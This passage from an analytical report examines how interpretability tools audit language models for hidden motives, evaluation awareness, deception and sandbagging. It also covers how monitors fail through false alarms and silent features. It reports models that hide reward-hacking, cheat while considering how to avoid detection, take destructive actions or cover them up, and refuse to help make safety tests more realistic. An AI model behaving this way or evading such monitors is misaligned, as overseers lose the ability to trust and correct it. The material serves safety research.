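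Some of the failures may have occurred partly because training damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models without explanation training and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. Retraining the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, did less damage. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the models that regained the most general ability.

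### Finding a hidden motive with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs, which describe activations in sentences, on one model with a more elaborate hidden behaviour. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

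To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover the reason behind the behaviours, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with an NLA succeeded even when they could not search the model's training data, and the NLA also helped when they could search all of it. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. Their features revealed individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not what connected them.

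The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the invented study. The researchers trained both tools on general text that did not mention the study. Some of what the NLA wrote may therefore have come from what it had already learned instead of from the activation. This is acceptable if the aim is to find the secret, but it weakens the evidence that the activation contained it. Starting the NLA from a model without this knowledge would help to separate the two sources.

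The benefit also depended on the conditions. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, they found the invented study almost at once by searching for "reward model", and the NLA gave no further benefit. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

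### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in what the investigator has to find. In AuditBench and the reward-model trial, the answer is often a concept that has no obvious place in the conversation, such as reward models in a request for an omelette recipe, so a tool can help simply by mentioning it. In Pando, every relevant concept is already in the input, and the investigator has to work out which ones affect the decision, which a list of active concepts can't show.

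The tools also need different prior knowledge. A fixed dictionary can describe a secret only if its features cover the idea, while an NLA can describe any idea its vocabulary can express. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents using an SAE succeeded on the reward-model trial only when the SAE's training data included the documents about the invented study.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

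One objection to all these trials is that a behaviour planted by a short, narrow training run may leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk with seven methods, which they adjusted until the models showed the quirk about equally often.

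Activation oracles identified the quirks 41% of the time on average. This fell to 11% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise, and to 16% when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers. Most of the stronger results also required a comparison with a version of the model from before it had the quirk, and auditors of a real model may not have that version. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

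These were small models with trivial quirks, so the percentages may not apply to large ones. Narrow training can make a planted behaviour easier to find by leaving obvious traces, or harder to find by damaging the model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A success rate from a single training method is therefore weak evidence about any other model.

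Karvonen, Ong and colleagues replied in August 2026 with *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They searched thousands of ordinary conversations for surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function call `randomNum(10, 2)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the result would be between 2 and 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

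Each such experiment becomes a test question. A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. An explanation that captures the cause of the behaviour should improve these predictions.

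None of the three tools tested (SAE features, NLAs and activation oracles) improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result, and extensive attempts to improve the prompts and settings did not change it.

The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes corrected a prediction but at other times misled the predictor or left out the relevant fact. The output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, NLA texts explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. As in Pando, the relevant concepts were already in the prompt, so knowing that they were active added little.

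Karvonen and colleagues say that a language model could guess the causes from a description of the behaviour alone in all four published NLA case studies they examined. They are replying to defenders of these tools, who often argue that the tools are meant for generating hypotheses, not for choosing between them. The reply weakens the case for a unique benefit, although a tool could still save time by pointing to the right hypothesis sooner.

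Training on the results of earlier edits made models much better at predicting how new edits would affect their own behaviour. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, they predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The improvement is therefore not evidence that a model uses special access to its own internals.

The test was limited to tools that only read activations, because a predictor that could change them would come close to running the experiment itself. This excluded steering and patching. The study also did not test gradient methods, which had worked best in Pando. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

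The questions are also all about causes that someone can test by changing the prompt, which is more reliable than any explanation. Developers most need internal evidence when no change to the prompt would settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider the failure a bad sign for such cases, but their experiment did not include any.

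## Use in release decisions and oversight

Developers already use such explanations when they assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests, is a detailed public example. It covers SAE features, attribution graphs, activation oracles and steering, as well as ordinary tests of behaviour.

Much of this work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its written reasoning may not mention that it recognised the test.

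### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic looked for signs that a model recognized a blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. In the scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that engineer. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had an activation oracle describe the activation at each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether the descriptions mentioned a test, and a response counted as aware if any of them did. A very high share of responses counted as aware, including many that never mentioned a test.

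This counting rule makes a high rate easy to reach. If an oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, independently each time, the rule would count $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of responses as aware. The analysis doesn't include ordinary conversations for comparison, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Anthropic later made such a comparison with a different tool, natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote down any suspicion. The figure was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations. NLAs make many false claims, but the low rate in real conversations shows that they do not report tests everywhere. They could still be reporting a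 test whenever the text looks like a benchmark problem. A comparison with real coding requests of the same kind would help to check this.

To find out whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed that awareness by steering. The researchers computed four directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "this is an ordinary conversation" from those for "this is a test". They subtracted each direction from the model's activations as it ran. As controls, they used directions from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

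Suppressing one of the four directions greatly reduced written mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The controls and the other three directions had much smaller effects. Only one of four directions that supposedly represent the same thing had a clear effect, so the result may depend on something specific to that direction's pair of prompts.

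Anthropic suggests that the increase may mean the model is more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. It also suggests that the question "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the question would also arise in real use. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero under steering. This is only partly reassuring, because the oracle still detected signs of awareness in a fairly high share of the steered blackmail responses.

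Two outside organisations also tested Opus 4.6 before release. One was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had three working days. It found that the model mentioned an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations, one real and one simulated, was the evaluation, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% and 62% for the earlier models. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the model can recognise tests without saying so, although answering a direct question does not show that it considers the matter unprompted.

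Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received two early versions of the model and found that they often said they knew they were being tested. It decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Both checks examined the model's behaviour, so neither confirmed what the oracle had decoded.

The finding contributed indirectly to the release decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer decided that Opus 4.6 needed the third level of safeguards. Their decision depended on whether the model could automate the work of a junior researcher or substantially help state programmes to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Decoded activations do not show whether the model could do either.

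They mattered for the separate question of whether the behavioural tests could be trusted. Anthropic concluded that improved tests, interpretability and the model's behaviour in pilot use, taken together, showed that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important alignment problems. It also stated that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it had found affected its deployment assessment.

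### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the researchers used SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradients to find which ones had causal effects. This is better than ranking features by activity, which predicted causal effects poorly in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed it considering how to avoid detection.

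In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated that it knew these actions were transgressive. A transcript may not show whether a model broke a rule knowingly or by mistake, and the remedies differ. But features about rule-breaking could also fire because the text discusses permissions and restrictions. Running the same task with the action explicitly permitted would test this.

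Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic scored white-box evidence about this model by having an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit and a judge rate it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

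cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts still doesn't know whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The rating also makes a causal claim on the basis of a judge's reading. Steering, as with Opus 4.6, or rewriting the prompts to look more realistic would test that claim directly.

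This evidence also contributes to Anthropic's broader argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training used for these models, and the alignment assessment, which includes white-box evidence. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If so, the behavioural part of the assessment is weaker, and the argument depends more on the white-box evidence.

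### From full understanding to monitoring

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

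One reason is that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act as it did, which a transcript may not show.

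Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on testable tasks. The first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compared SAE features between training checkpoints and found a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

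The new aim is more achievable because a monitor does not have to explain the whole model. But researchers have so far checked most explanations against text, which they cannot do when the model writes nothing down. This makes monitors hardest to validate in the cases that motivated the change.

### Four uses and the evidence they need

Auditors can use feature-based evidence to suggest a hypothesis, corroborate another test's result, flag a possible danger or certify that a danger is absent. All four uses occur in the Opus 4.6 audit, though Anthropic does not classify them this way.

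| Use | Example from Opus 4.6 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | Deception features prompted an investigation of a misreported calculation | Little in advance, if an independent test follows |
| Corroborate another test | A "say 48" feature matched an error in the training data | Sources of error that differ from the other test's |
| Raise an alarm | Researchers monitored chosen features during training | Measured recall and false-alarm rate, at a realistic frequency of bad cases |
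| Certify absence | No new concealment features fired during a suspicious refusal | Strong evidence that the features would have fired |

If a hypothesis is wrong, researchers lose only the time they spend testing it. In the earlier example of the rigged calculation tool, features related to bugs and deception first led researchers to suspect that Opus 4.6 intended to deceive when it reported 491 instead of 492. The attribution graph then pointed to a more innocent cause.

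The explanation based on deception features was still useful, although further tests changed its interpretation. The features fired after the model had written "491", and an activation oracle described the response at that point as deceptive. When researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

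Corroboration is stronger when the sources can't share a mistake. On one geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, but kept writing 48. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, applied to the same text, described 48 as the standard answer. Both tools read the model's activations, so they might share an error. Training records, which don't depend on any feature dictionary or label, also showed that the data contained the wrong answer and that training had rewarded the model for giving it.

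### Alarms and false alarms

During training, Anthropic monitored features linked to evaluation awareness, deception and distress on a fraction of transcripts, and a Claude-based filter then picked out the concerning cases. One class of awareness features fired for a genuine reason on about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. Some of these transcripts came from impossible tasks, such as proving a false theorem or querying an empty database. The researchers could therefore see which training tasks provoked suspicion. However, the model usually voiced its suspicion in those cases, so a text search might have found many of them.

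Anthropic did not report how many cases the features missed, so the true frequency of awareness may be higher than 1 in 1,000. If the features caught half the cases, the true rate would be 2 in 1,000.

In everyday use, dangerous behaviour may be much rarer. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one exchange in 10,000 is bad. In a million exchanges, there are 100 bad ones and 999,900 harmless ones:

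| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad exchanges | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The monitor raises 10,089 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are correct. If one exchange in 1,000 were bad, about 8% of the alarms would be correct. The number of alarms would hardly change, because almost all of them come from harmless exchanges. The false-alarm rate therefore largely determines the workload, but predicting what share of the alarms will be correct also requires an estimate of how common bad exchanges are.

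A second check that examines only the flagged exchanges can greatly reduce the workload. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19 bad exchanges, while the first alone misses 10.

A developer could instead flag an exchange if either check is triggered. The pair would catch 99 of the 100 bad exchanges but raise nearly 20,000 false alarms, and both checks would have to run on every exchange. This may be worthwhile for a catastrophic danger, but probably not for a minor one.

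Two-stage checking also makes slow methods practical. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation they describe. A probe or SAE feature needs little compute, so it could screen every exchange and pass about 1% to an NLA or a person.

These gains shrink if the two checks make the same mistakes. A "deception" feature and a language model reading the transcript may both wrongly flag spy novels. If the second check accepts 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 false alarms remain alongside the 81 true ones, and fewer than 3% of the remaining alarms are correct.

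A second check that relies on the text is also likely to dismiss an alarm if the transcript looks innocent, but a developer needs a white-box monitor for those cases. Such dismissals could be one reason why the awareness that surfaced in Anthropic's training transcripts was usually verbalised. To avoid discarding these alarms, a developer could run intervention tests on a random sample of them.

Alarms also depend on the monitor staying valid as the model changes. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot of Opus 4.6 and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity were stable on others. Experiments on updated models have shown that both measures can stay stable while the latents that fire change. The monitored features' recall and false-alarm rates therefore need checking on the new snapshot too, because a lack of alarms may otherwise mean that the monitor no longer detects what it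 was built to detect.

### Why absence is the hardest to certify

One case in the Opus 4.6 audit shows how tempting it is to draw conclusions from a failure to find relevant features. The model refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying this would undermine safety evaluations. That made little sense, since the aim was to improve the tests, and the researchers wondered whether the model was hiding its real reason. They looked for features related to concealment, deception or false excuses. The only ones active at that point in the response were already active on the request itself, and the researchers attributed those to how the model saw the request.

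That is a reasonable finding to report, but there are several ways in which such features could stay silent during a real cover story:

- Absorption: a more specific latent, perhaps for excuses about research ethics, may fire in place of the general one.
- A misleading label: the "concealment" latent may track the topic and not the act, as may have happened with the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested.
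- A missing feature: the dictionary may have no latent for the concept, especially if it was rare in the SAE's training text.
- The wrong place: Anthropic's SAE read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the information may be readable only elsewhere.

Excluding features that were already active adds another risk, because the same latent could represent both the user's request and the model's intention.

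Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model lies throughout a certain kind of conversation. A "lying" feature fires on 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers. If it stays silent on one answer, the probability that the model is lying falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 1.1\%$$

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the feature doesn't track this kind of lie at all, and fires on 1% of answers whether they are true or not. Silence on a lie then has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.545$, and the result is

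$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.545}{0.1 \times 0.545 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 5.8\%$$

The same doubt reduces the value of an alarm much less. If the feature fires, the probability that the model is lying is about 91% when the developer fully trusts the feature and 83% when there is a 50% chance that the feature is useless. A developer can therefore learn something from an alarm even if the feature is questionable, but needs a good feature to learn anything from its silence.

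Testing more answers does not solve the problem, because a feature that doesn't track these lies will fail to fire on nearly all of them. Even a thousand results in which it doesn't fire could not bring the probability below about 5%. The developer needs evidence about the feature itself, for example from testing it on known lies of the same kind, told by the same version of the model. If it fires on all of 300 such lies, its true miss rate for that kind is probably below 1%. For the most serious dangers, such as a model that conceals its aims until after release, nobody has 300 known cases. Researchers can plant such behaviours in a model instead, but the results depend heavily on how they do it.

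A related danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. Suppressing Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness and refusal did not improve its scores on two biology tasks, and a review of 1,000 transcripts found no explicit sandbagging. But Anthropic rightly warns that this kind of assessment could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model doesn't put in writing.

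### Arguments for and against relying on it

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because that serves some other aim. One would expect both such a model and a safe one to pass every test. Internal evidence can, at least in principle, distinguish them, and it becomes more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Developers have also already used it to find fixable causes of problems, such as the mismatched translations that led Opus 4.6 to switch languages unexpectedly.

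Barez and colleagues also name the main danger of using such explanations, which is false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. A developer who sees no deception features may stop looking for deception, and would then have been better off without the explanation. Results from controlled trials are not good enough to dismiss this worry. In AuditBench, the best tools were black-box, and none of the white-box tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested improved predictions of natural behaviour.

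It also matters who produces the evidence, because outsiders can repeat a behavioural test on a released model but generally cannot read a closed model's activations or inspect the developer's dictionary. In its comparison of training checkpoints, Anthropic manually inspected the features that had changed most and published some of the more notable and interpretable ones. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but readers can't tell how many features were ambiguous or whether another analyst would have chosen the same ones. Giving outside testers access to activations and labelled test cases would address this better than publishing more examples.

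Using alarms to change the model can also cause problems. Removing training tasks that set off a feature is fairly safe, but training the model until the feature stops firing is risky because it may remove the signal and leave the behaviour. The developer would need a separate monitor that played no part in training to check whether the behaviour remains.

These objections are strongest against using feature evidence to certify that a model is safe. They have less force where feature evidence can only add concern, for example where an alarm triggers an investigation but the absence of one never cancels a behavioural test. Under that rule, a bad feature can waste effort or miss a danger that the other tests must catch anyway, but it can't make a release look safer than it does on the other tests alone.

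### Company frameworks and the law

The release process Anthropic describes for Opus 4.6 relies on capability tests, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, expert judgment and internal review. It does not require feature-based evidence, but Anthropic accepts such evidence in its risk reports as part of the alignment assessment. The company has not published a minimum recall, a maximum false-alarm rate or a retesting rule for features used this way.

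The law also leaves developers to decide whether to use interpretability. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but does not specify interpretability. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it requires that human overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and mentions interpretation tools as one aid. An overseer could meet that requirement without access to features. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the methods. Developers may therefore offer feature-based evidence under both laws, but neither sets a standard for validating it.
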